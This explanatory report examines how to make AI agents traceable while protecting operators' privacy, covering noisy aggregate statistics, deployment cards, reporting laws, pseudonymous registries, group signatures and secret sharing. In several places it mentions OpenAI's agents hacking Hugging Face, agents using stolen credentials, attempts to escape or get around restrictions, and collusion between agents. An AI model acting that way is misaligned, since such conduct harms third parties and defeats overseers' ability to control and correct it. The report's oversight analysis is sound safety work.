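Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. Attackers learn which dates a study covers only after it is over, and their conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge amount of traffic. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London also tried for two weeks to identify users from the three outside studies and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Their objection would be stronger against a government reporting scheme, because everyone knows in advance which dates a quarterly report will cover.

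In *differential privacy*, the publisher adds random noise to its figures so that any result is almost as likely with a particular record in the data as without it. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how close the two probabilities must be. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, or about 1.65 when epsilon is 0.5. This guarantee holds regardless of what an attacker already knows, and it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

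Suppose a provider publishes the number of agents that made payments yesterday, with an epsilon of 0.5 and each agent counted as one record. A standard method is to add random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and is symmetric. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 2.8 agents.

| True number of agents | Range containing 95% of published counts |
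|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,994 to 10,006 |
| 100 | 94 to 106 |
| 1 | −5 to 7 |
| 0 | −6 to 6 |

The noise is negligible in a count of 10,000 agents, but it hides a single one. A regulator that investigated whenever the published count reached 5 would do so 4.1% of the time when there were no such agents and 6.8% of the time when there was one.

Noise that hides an agent doesn't necessarily hide its operator. Hiding whether an operator with 1,000 agents is in the data would require noise a thousand times larger, with a standard deviation of about 2,800, which would make even the count of 10,000 unreliable. Frequent reports also weaken the privacy guarantee. For an agent that is active all week, seven daily counts at an epsilon of 0.5 each add up to an epsilon of 3.5, which raises the limit on the probability ratio from 1.65 to 33.

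Google researchers built differential privacy into *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system similar to Clio. It adds noise when it groups conversations and again when it counts the conversations in each group, and it skips groups that look too small. It then counts how often keywords from a fixed list appear in each group, again with noise. The model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords, so it can't leak the conversations themselves. More recent work, such as *SHIP* (2026), uses *Urania* as a baseline.

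*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. The total epsilon was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. The noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used for different purposes, but the researchers could still describe what people were asking for. A government could probably use the same method to learn which sectors use agents.

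### When one agent matters

Suppose a provider's monitors flag 1,000 agent sessions a week for trying to get around restrictions. If a new model raised the number to 3,000, the change would be obvious despite the noise, and the provider could withdraw the model without tracing individual agents. Aggregate statistics are therefore useful for detecting faults that many agents share, one of the dangers that worried Chan, Ezell and colleagues.

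One more agent, attempting something catastrophic, would raise the count from 1,000 to 1,001. Removing the privacy noise would hardly make that increase easier to detect, because chance alone would move such a count by about 32 in a typical week, more than ten times as much as the noise.

The noise that differential privacy adds matters for events that almost never happen, such as an agent trying to order the DNA of a dangerous virus. A rise from zero to one would be alarming, but differential privacy is designed to hide a change that small. Governments would do better to leave such events out of the statistics and require companies to report each one.

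### From an anomaly to an inquiry

Investigators can also use statistics to decide which accounts to examine. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it removes the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. In one case described by Tamkin and colleagues, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinated and removed them.

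A government could use the same two stages with less access to customers' names. A regulator would receive only totals and ask the provider to explain any unusual one. The provider could check the underlying sessions and reply, for example, that one customer's badly configured agents had caused the rise. Officials would seek the customer's name only if they suspected a crime, and they would need a court order to get it.

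In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) suggest similar layers for the records, with role-based access and separate retention rules for routine data and evidence. They warn that the logs that make agents accountable can become a form of surveillance. With a two-stage system, fewer people see those logs, but the provider still has to keep them.

Aggregate reporting may also be too slow. The agents' log in the Hugging Face case covers five days in July, and a quarterly report would have appeared no earlier than October. To stop an attack like that, the provider would have to watch exact counts continuously and add noise only to the figures it publishes.

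The method works better for slower changes. Stein found a trend towards tools that let agents make cryptocurrency payments, and suggests that regulators could use such findings to decide whom to interview and what usage data to request.

### Model deployment cards

Companies could publish some of these figures in *model deployment cards*, which Hadfield and colleagues propose for reporting how models behave after release. One part would cover customers' use, including misuse, attempts to defeat safeguards and incidents reported to the police. The other would cover the company's own use, including cheating, collusion between agents and attempts to escape. Companies might publish a card each quarter and reserve some details for auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues hope that one company's example would put pressure on the rest, and they expect the cards to be fairly easy to produce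 because companies already have most of the data.

The part about internal use could matter most for catastrophic risk, since OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A card for April to June 2026 could have mentioned the wiki posts and the suspicious activity that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June. To warn anyone before the attack, though, OpenAI would have had to recognise both events as signs of a wider problem and publish the card within days of the end of the quarter.

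Figures from different companies would be hard to compare. Suppose one company's agents make 100 escape attempts and it detects 80, while another's make 300 and it detects 30. The second company would report fewer attempts even though its agents made three times as many. A useful report would therefore need to include how much of its agents' activity the company monitors and how many planted escape attempts its monitors catch in tests.

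### What the law requires

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. None of these laws requires agents to carry identifiers, and neither does the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Incident reports | Outside checks | Who must be identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
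| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Within 15 days | No audit required | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | No audit required | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Required | Annual independent audits from 2028 | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers over general-purpose models in force since August 2026 | Required, usually within 15 days | The Commission can evaluate models | The provider |

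The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois audit requirement the first in any state. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

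Incident reports under California's SB 53 don't have to name a user or an agent. A report gives the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

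The main weakness of SB 53 is its reporting threshold. As passed in 2025, the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the law didn't cover the OpenAI agents' hacking. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and State Senator Scott Wiener told Pho that the veto was a mistake. With a lower threshold, officials would have learned of the Hugging Face attack without any agent needing an identifier.

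The law may soon change. OpenAI asked California in August to expand the state's safeguards, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). In November the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring traceability, because its rules for high-risk systems include record-keeping and monitoring after release. But those records describe what a system did and don't link it to an owner. Jenkins and colleagues also note that the Act assigns duties to roles such as provider and deployer, which are awkward to apply when one agent combines parts from several companies. The logs needed to explain an incident may belong to a different company from the one responsible for overseeing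 the agent.

### Dishonest reports and missing agents

Most of these figures come from companies with an interest in looking good. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* points out that every number in the Codex study came from OpenAI, which sells Codex. A company can also be slow to report bad news, as OpenAI was with the Medicare breach.

Differential privacy could make small omissions easier to hide, because a company that publishes a count of 1 when the true figure is 6 can blame the added noise. To detect this, an auditor would need to see the exact count and check how the company generated the noise. Illinois's audits could eventually provide this access, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report what a company has left out. Outside measurements can also help reveal omissions. For example, if a provider reported that few of its agents made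 payments while downloads of payment tools were rising sharply, a regulator would have a reason to ask why.

Even when providers report honestly, their figures can be hard to add up. An agent that uses models from two providers will appear in both companies' reports, so if one counts 10,000 agents and the other 8,000, the true total could be anywhere from 10,000 to 18,000. If both providers recorded the same random identifier for each agent, a statistical agency could remove the duplicates without learning any names, but the identifier would reduce privacy as much as any other pseudonym that works across providers.

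Some agents don't appear in aggregate reports at all. Anthropic's outside researchers received no data from its Team, Enterprise or API customers, and Anthropic's own study of agents left out tasks that only a few customers were performing. Customers with zero data retention may leave nothing to analyse. A person who runs a downloaded model on private hardware appears in no provider's statistics and wouldn't have to report anything under the American laws, which put reporting duties on developers.

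## How much identity each safety purpose needs

Most designs for agent IDs fall between statistics, which identify nobody, and a public register, which would identify every operator. The best design depends on the purpose. A lawsuit requires a name, but a warning may need only a contact address that somebody monitors.

### One agent, several pseudonyms

Hadfield and colleagues base their proposal on *pairwise pseudonymous identifiers*, which give an agent a different pseudonym for each business it deals with. Two businesses therefore can't tell from the pseudonyms alone that they share a customer. A third-party registry records which person or company is responsible for the agent behind each pseudonym.

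Suppose Dana wants an agent to rent servers. Dana proves their identity to the registry and registers the agent. Everyone who later relies on the agent's pseudonyms has to trust that the registry checked Dana's documents properly, and Dana has to trust the registry to keep the documents secret.

The agent rents a server from a hosting company as 7F3K and buys a web address from another company as 92QM. The hosting company can ask the registry whether 7F3K is valid. For a larger order it might also ask for parts of the agent's profile, which would list the agent's AI models, the tests they have been through, what the agent may do and who approved that. The hosting company has to trust these answers. A registry that answers a query about every purchase can also compile a history of them all, which is a less obvious risk for Dana. The registry could avoid this by giving the agent a signed, short-lived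 certificate that businesses check for themselves.

A week later the server starts probing a hospital's network. The hospital traces the traffic to the hosting company, which suspends the server and reports 7F3K to the registry. The registry forwards the complaint to Dana. The hospital has to trust both companies to act promptly, but nobody outside the registry has learned Dana's name.

If the hospital wants to sue, it asks a court to order disclosure. Hadfield and colleagues propose that a neutral third party hold the sensitive data and release all or part of it through due process if the agent's actions caused harm. With partial release, the court can give the hospital Dana's name without revealing that 92QM is also Dana's. Everyone depends on the court to refuse weak requests, but the proposal doesn't specify how much evidence of harm the court should demand.

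The harm condition works better for lawsuits than for preventing catastrophes. If an agent tried to order the DNA of a dangerous virus and the supplier refused, nobody would have been harmed, but the police would badly want to know who was responsible. A registry meant to prevent catastrophes would therefore have to allow disclosure after a serious attempt.

Pseudonyms also achieve little when the transaction gives the customer away. A shop that delivers chairs to Dana's office needs the address.

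### Group signatures

The hosting company recognises 7F3K when the agent comes back. A *group signature*, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, prevents even this. If 10,000 operators join a group, each has a different secret signing key, but anyone can check all their signatures with the same public key. The hosting company learns that some member of the group signed a request, but it can't tell whether two requests came from the same member.

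An *opening authority* holds a separate key that reveals which member made a given signature. In a well-designed scheme, the authority can open every valid signature, even if members conspire to prevent it. If members generate their own secrets, the authority can't forge a signature in a member's name. This protects innocent operators from a corrupt official, but not from a thief who copies their key.

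The opening authority takes no part in ordinary purchases, so it can't compile Dana's history as the registry could. But it can open any signature it receives, so Dana has to trust it to wait for a court order. Businesses still have to trust whoever admits members to the group.

A group signature hides too much for some safety purposes. For example, a hosting company that bans an agent can't recognise it if it returns an hour later. Some schemes therefore add a tag that stays the same whenever a member signs for the same business, which in effect brings back the pairwise pseudonym.

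### Splitting the power to unmask

In both designs, a single organisation can unmask everybody. *Secret sharing*, which Adi Shamir described in 1979, divides that power among several holders. The secret can be pictured as the height at which a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each holder gets a different point on the line. A line through one point could cross the axis at any height, so a single holder learns nothing about the secret, but any two holders can draw the line and read off the secret. A parabola would require three holders. Real systems use arithmetic with remainders instead of a drawing.

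The secret could be the key to the registry's files or the opening authority's key. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance per year of improperly giving up its share and an 80% chance of answering an urgent request within an hour. If the holders behave independently, the arrangement determines both risks:

| Holders who must agree | Chance of improper disclosure in a year | Chance of an answer within an hour |
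|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | Less than 0.0001% | 33% |

Requiring three of five holders is better than relying on a single holder, both for preventing improper disclosure and for answering urgent requests quickly. Requiring all five nearly rules out improper disclosure, but two in three urgent requests would wait more than an hour for an answer.

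These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent of one another. Five holders in one country answer to the same government, which could demand all five shares at once. Holders in several countries would be harder to coerce and probably slower to respond.

### Cancelling an ID without naming anyone

A registry can cancel a credential by publishing a *status list*, a string of zeros and ones in which every credential has its own position. The registry changes the zero for Dana's credential to a one, and businesses that check the list turn the agent away without learning whose it is.

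Pairwise pseudonyms complicate cancelling an agent. If Dana's agent has 40 of them, the registry has to change 40 entries, and anyone who compares today's list with yesterday's may guess that all 40 belong to the same agent. The registry could instead issue certificates that last a day and stop renewing them when it cancels an agent, but the agent could then keep acting for up to a day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took almost 3,900 actions in one day.

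With group signatures, the registry can publish a value that lets everyone recognise a cancelled member's signatures. In some schemes the value also works on old signatures, so businesses can link everything the member ever signed, though they still can't see the member's name. Investigators would welcome this after an attack, but it would be a harsh penalty for an operator who had only lost a key.

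Cancelling an ID stops only the agent's dealings with businesses that check it. Switching the agent off still requires its host or provider.

### Number plates and drones

Hadfield et al. and Chan et al. both compare agent IDs to vehicle number plates, a long-tested accountable pseudonym. Plates work partly because the police can stop a car without one. A website can't easily tell an unlabelled agent from a person, and it has no one it can physically stop.

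A car's number plate leads to the registered keeper, who may not have been driving. A criminal can also copy the plate of a similar car, so its innocent owner gets the fines. Investigators have already seen AI agents do the equivalent by using stolen credentials.

Drones are a closer parallel because their identifiers depend on software that the owner may be able to change. Under the US *Remote ID* rules, a drone broadcasts its position and an identifying number, which police can in principle match to a registration. DroneLife (2025) reports on a government-funded study, led by Ryan Wallace of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, that used sensors to collect the broadcasts. Barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting. The sensors picked up signals reliably within a mile and almost never beyond ten miles.

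Some of the failures came from manufacturers. DroneDJ (2024) describes tests by the drone-detection company SkySafe, which found that some older models let pilots turn the broadcast off in an app. One EXO drone was sold as Remote ID-equipped but broadcast nothing. Of the Parrot drones that did broadcast, 43% used numbers in the wrong format, because older models followed a French standard. SkySafe sells detection equipment, so it gains from publicising these gaps, but Wallace's study is consistent with these findings.

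The law firm Rupprecht Law calculated that 4,612 registered aircraft from four manufacturers, or 62% of those it counted, appeared not to comply with the rules. It suspects that many of their operators don't know the rules. If so, a missing signal is very weak evidence of a pilot's intentions, and investigators looking for ownerless agents would face the same problem.

The police often couldn't use the signals that did exist. GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no timeline for giving police access to registration data. GAO explained that finding the operator was one of the biggest problems for officers, and that they might lack the equipment to read Remote ID even when a drone had it. According to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using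 new detection tool*, a local police department told reporters during a wave of drone sightings in New Jersey that it was unaware of any FAA database for Remote ID.

Gaps in coverage, accuracy and lookup speed compound. If half of all agents carried a pseudonym, 80% of those pseudonyms were correct, and investigators could look up half of the correct ones in time, they would identify one agent in five. The agents they missed would include nearly all those whose operators were trying to hide.

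### The lowest level that would do

The table gives the least identifying arrangement that would serve each purpose, assuming that the agent carries an honest label.

| Purpose | Lowest sufficient level | What the label should single out | Who must learn the operator's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning an operator | Provider, with a reference number only the provider can decode | The account | Nobody new |
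| Stopping an agent | The same | The instance and its sub-agents | Nobody new |
| Linking repeat incidents | Persistent pseudonym | The operator | Nobody |
| Suing | Accountable pseudonym | The operator, and the agent that did the harm | The claimant, after a court order |
| Prosecuting | Accountable pseudonym, or good provider records | The operator, and the agent that did the harm | Police and prosecutors, after a court order |
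| Insuring | Accountable pseudonym, such as a policy number | The insured agent | The insurer |
| Finding ownerless agents | Accountable pseudonym that somebody recently renewed | The instance | Nobody, unless the renewal lapses |
| National statistics | None, or a random number to remove duplicates | The agent or session | Nobody |

*Warning an operator.* The moderator of the German wiki needed an emergency contact at OpenAI, which was running the agents itself. When the operator is a customer, the provider must also know which customer to warn. A reference number in the label can tell it, and the number can change with every request so that nobody else can use it to track the customer. An agent running on a private copy of a model has no provider, so a registry would have to forward the message.

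Stopping an agent requires the company that runs it to switch it off. A label for each instance and its sub-agents lets the company do this without switching off the copies that are behaving well.

A label meant to link repeat incidents should follow the operator, because an operator can discard a misbehaving agent and start another. Chan and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. A registry that gave every new agent a fresh pseudonym would make these attacks easy.

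Experts disagree about whether an agent's activity should be linkable across businesses. Chan and colleagues say one benefit of agent IDs is that they could reveal an agent harming several services. Flanagan is particularly worried about letting services connect a person's activities across different parts of life. A registry could address much of both concerns by matching the records itself. If five businesses complained about five different pseudonyms, the registry would see that one operator was behind them all and could suspend that operator without telling the businesses whom they had in common. This would give the registry the power to exclude people from much of the economy, so operators would need a way to appeal.

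*Suing and prosecuting.* A claimant needs the operator's legal name to collect damages, but can get it after the harm occurs. Publishing every operator's name in advance would expose millions of people for the sake of a few lawsuits. Arbel and colleagues nevertheless want a public record of who owns an A-corp. That would make sense if customers needed to judge the owner before doing business with the A-corp.

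A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person is guilty, which takes more than a registration in that person's name. The main disagreement is over whether agents should carry any identifier before a crime is suspected. Chocron and colleagues would trace suspects on request through provider logs, while *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues for a standing system. Provider logs don't cover someone who runs a downloaded model, but such a person is also the least likely to give their agent an honest pseudonym.

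For insurance, a policy number is enough, but each insured agent should have its own so that an operator can't insure one agent and run a hundred under the same policy.

To find ownerless agents, a searcher needs to know whether anybody is responsible for an agent. Chan and colleagues point out that an ID could show that a real person is responsible without revealing who. Labels for each instance matter because an escaped copy could otherwise keep using its owner's valid ID. If the operator's own system issued every instance a one-day credential, an escaped copy would soon lack a valid one unless it had stolen the means to issue more.

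*National statistics.* Many figures, such as Stein's on payment tools, need no identifiers. Where companies' totals overlap, statisticians can use random numbers to remove the duplicates and then delete the numbers.

Most of the safety purposes in the table, then, don't require anyone new to learn a name. Lawsuits and prosecutions do need a name, but usually not right away. The main exception, which is not in the table, is DNA synthesis, where a company needs to know who the customer is before it fills an order.

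### When there is no time for a court

An agent might do catastrophic damage in an hour. To stop it, responders usually need to get a message to someone who can switch it off, which a registry can arrange in minutes if it has staff on duty at weekends. A court order to reveal the name behind the agent could take days, but that delay is a serious problem only if responders need the name within the hour.

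Police may need to find an operator urgently if the operator is ignoring messages or may have hidden more agents elsewhere. In a life-threatening emergency, a registry could release the operator's name immediately and have a judge review the decision the next day. Criminals could abuse this exception, as they have already obtained customer data from technology companies by sending forged emergency requests. If three of five escrow holders had to agree to the release, a forger would have to fool three organisations. In the earlier example, this rule would still produce an answer within an hour 94% of the time.

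### When behaviour gives the user away

A pseudonym may not hide much if the agent's behaviour reveals who is using it. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) examined agents that run on the user's own computer and research a question by browsing the web, typically visiting 70 to 140 websites. The researchers observed only what an internet provider can see, which is the names of the sites, the times of the visits and the amount of data, but not the pages.

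Researchers gave a language model a few examples of browsing records paired with the requests that produced them, then asked it to reconstruct new requests from the records alone. By their measure, it recovered over 73% of what the user wanted done and the kind of source involved. The attack worked best on GPT Researcher, which visits many sites, and less well on Browser Use. It remained effective when they hid 40% of the records. Their defences, such as adding decoy searches, reduced its success by an average of 29%.

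The researchers also tried to infer personal traits from a simulated week of browsing, and recovered up to 19 of 32. The users were invented, and the researchers had another model write requests that reflected selected traits, so real people's traits might be harder to infer. A language model also graded the reconstructed requests. The attack assumes that the user has no VPN and that site names travel unencrypted.

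None of this recovered anyone's name. An internet provider already knows its customer's name, so the danger for Dana is that it would also learn what the agent was researching. Businesses pose a more direct threat to pseudonyms, because by pooling their records they might match Dana's separate ones from the sites visited under each. Earlier work cited by Jeong and colleagues found that as few as four websites can single out most users in real browsing data. That result might not carry over fully, since the work concerned people's own browsing and an agent's choice of sites may depend more on its task than on its user.

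Pairwise pseudonyms remain useful against snooping by a single business. They offer much less protection from a company that handles traffic for thousands of websites, and none from the registry. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked logs tied to an agent's ID would let attackers see which sites it uses, and so where to plant malicious instructions. Pairwise pseudonyms could reduce this risk, because a leak from one business would reveal only the agent's visits there.

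A profile can be more revealing than a name. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a profile might include the agent's intent. Flanagan imagines a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs to know almost none of that. A broad category, such as "travel booking", would be enough to show when an agent strayed from its stated purpose.

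### When the registered owner is false

A registry's usefulness depends on the accuracy of its entries, but an attacker can register with stolen documents, a shell company or a hired stranger. If a registry detects 95% of false applications, an attacker who can keep applying under new identities has a better than even chance of getting at least one accepted in 14 attempts. If several registries compete, the attacker can also choose the most careless one, and honest registries may lose customers to it.

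Registries could share information about rejected applicants, charge a deposit that they keep if a registration proves false, and pay for part of the damage when they have been negligent. These measures would make false registration more expensive, which should deter a spammer who needs thousands of identities. They would do much less to deter someone planning one enormous attack, who needs only one identity and can spend months getting it.

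A false owner may still be a useful lead. A stranger hired to register as the owner has met somebody or received a payment, and a shell company had to file papers. But responders must treat the registered owner as a possible victim, as they would the owner of an API key that may have been stolen.

Credential theft after registration is easier to prevent. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues' (2026) report on the Singapore principles for managing agents, Google Cloud ties each agent's credentials to the computing environment it runs in, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. This would have defeated some of the credential theft in the Hugging Face case. It wouldn't help if an attacker took over the agent in its own environment, because the credentials would still work there.

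### The standards under construction

Several standards bodies are working on parts of agent identity. Bengio and colleagues report that China's national committee on information technology is developing standards for identity codes, registration and authentication that would cover both an agent's software and its running instances. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) group responsible for OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, spent part of the autumn asking whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement.

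The IETF project closest to traceability is AUDIT. In May 2026 Kühlewind asked for a session to set up a working group, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the request's official history. AUDIT still got a session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and gave the longest slot, 30 minutes, to an open discussion of what a working group should cover. Speakers presented uses for consumers, for companies setting up cloud services and for auditing audio and text.

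*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), published in September, gives a detailed design but is not an official standard. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had asked a booking agency's agent, which had asked an airline's, and the user can't tell which agent made the mistake.

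In their design, each party records its own part and attaches a shared reference number, so an auditor can put the records in order. The records cover what the user asked for, what each agent did, what authority it passed on and how its permissions changed. The auditor doesn't have to trust the agents, because the airline's system keeps its own record of the request it received. A party can also register a digital fingerprint of each record in a public log that nobody can change without being detected.

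The shared number is a pseudonym that works across companies, so it has the privacy problems that Flanagan describes. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it could reveal the size and shape of a company's operations and who took part in them. They suggest using a different number for each service where nobody needs to connect the records, or encrypting the number so that only a chosen auditor can read it. When work leaves a company, the company could replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code and keep the key.

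That last option is a form of identity escrow in which the company holds its own secrets. It suits a dispute over an airline ticket between firms that expect to do business again. In a catastrophe, the company with the key might be the one at fault. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened or with operators who all collude. They also say that using the records to stop an agent in real time is outside its scope.
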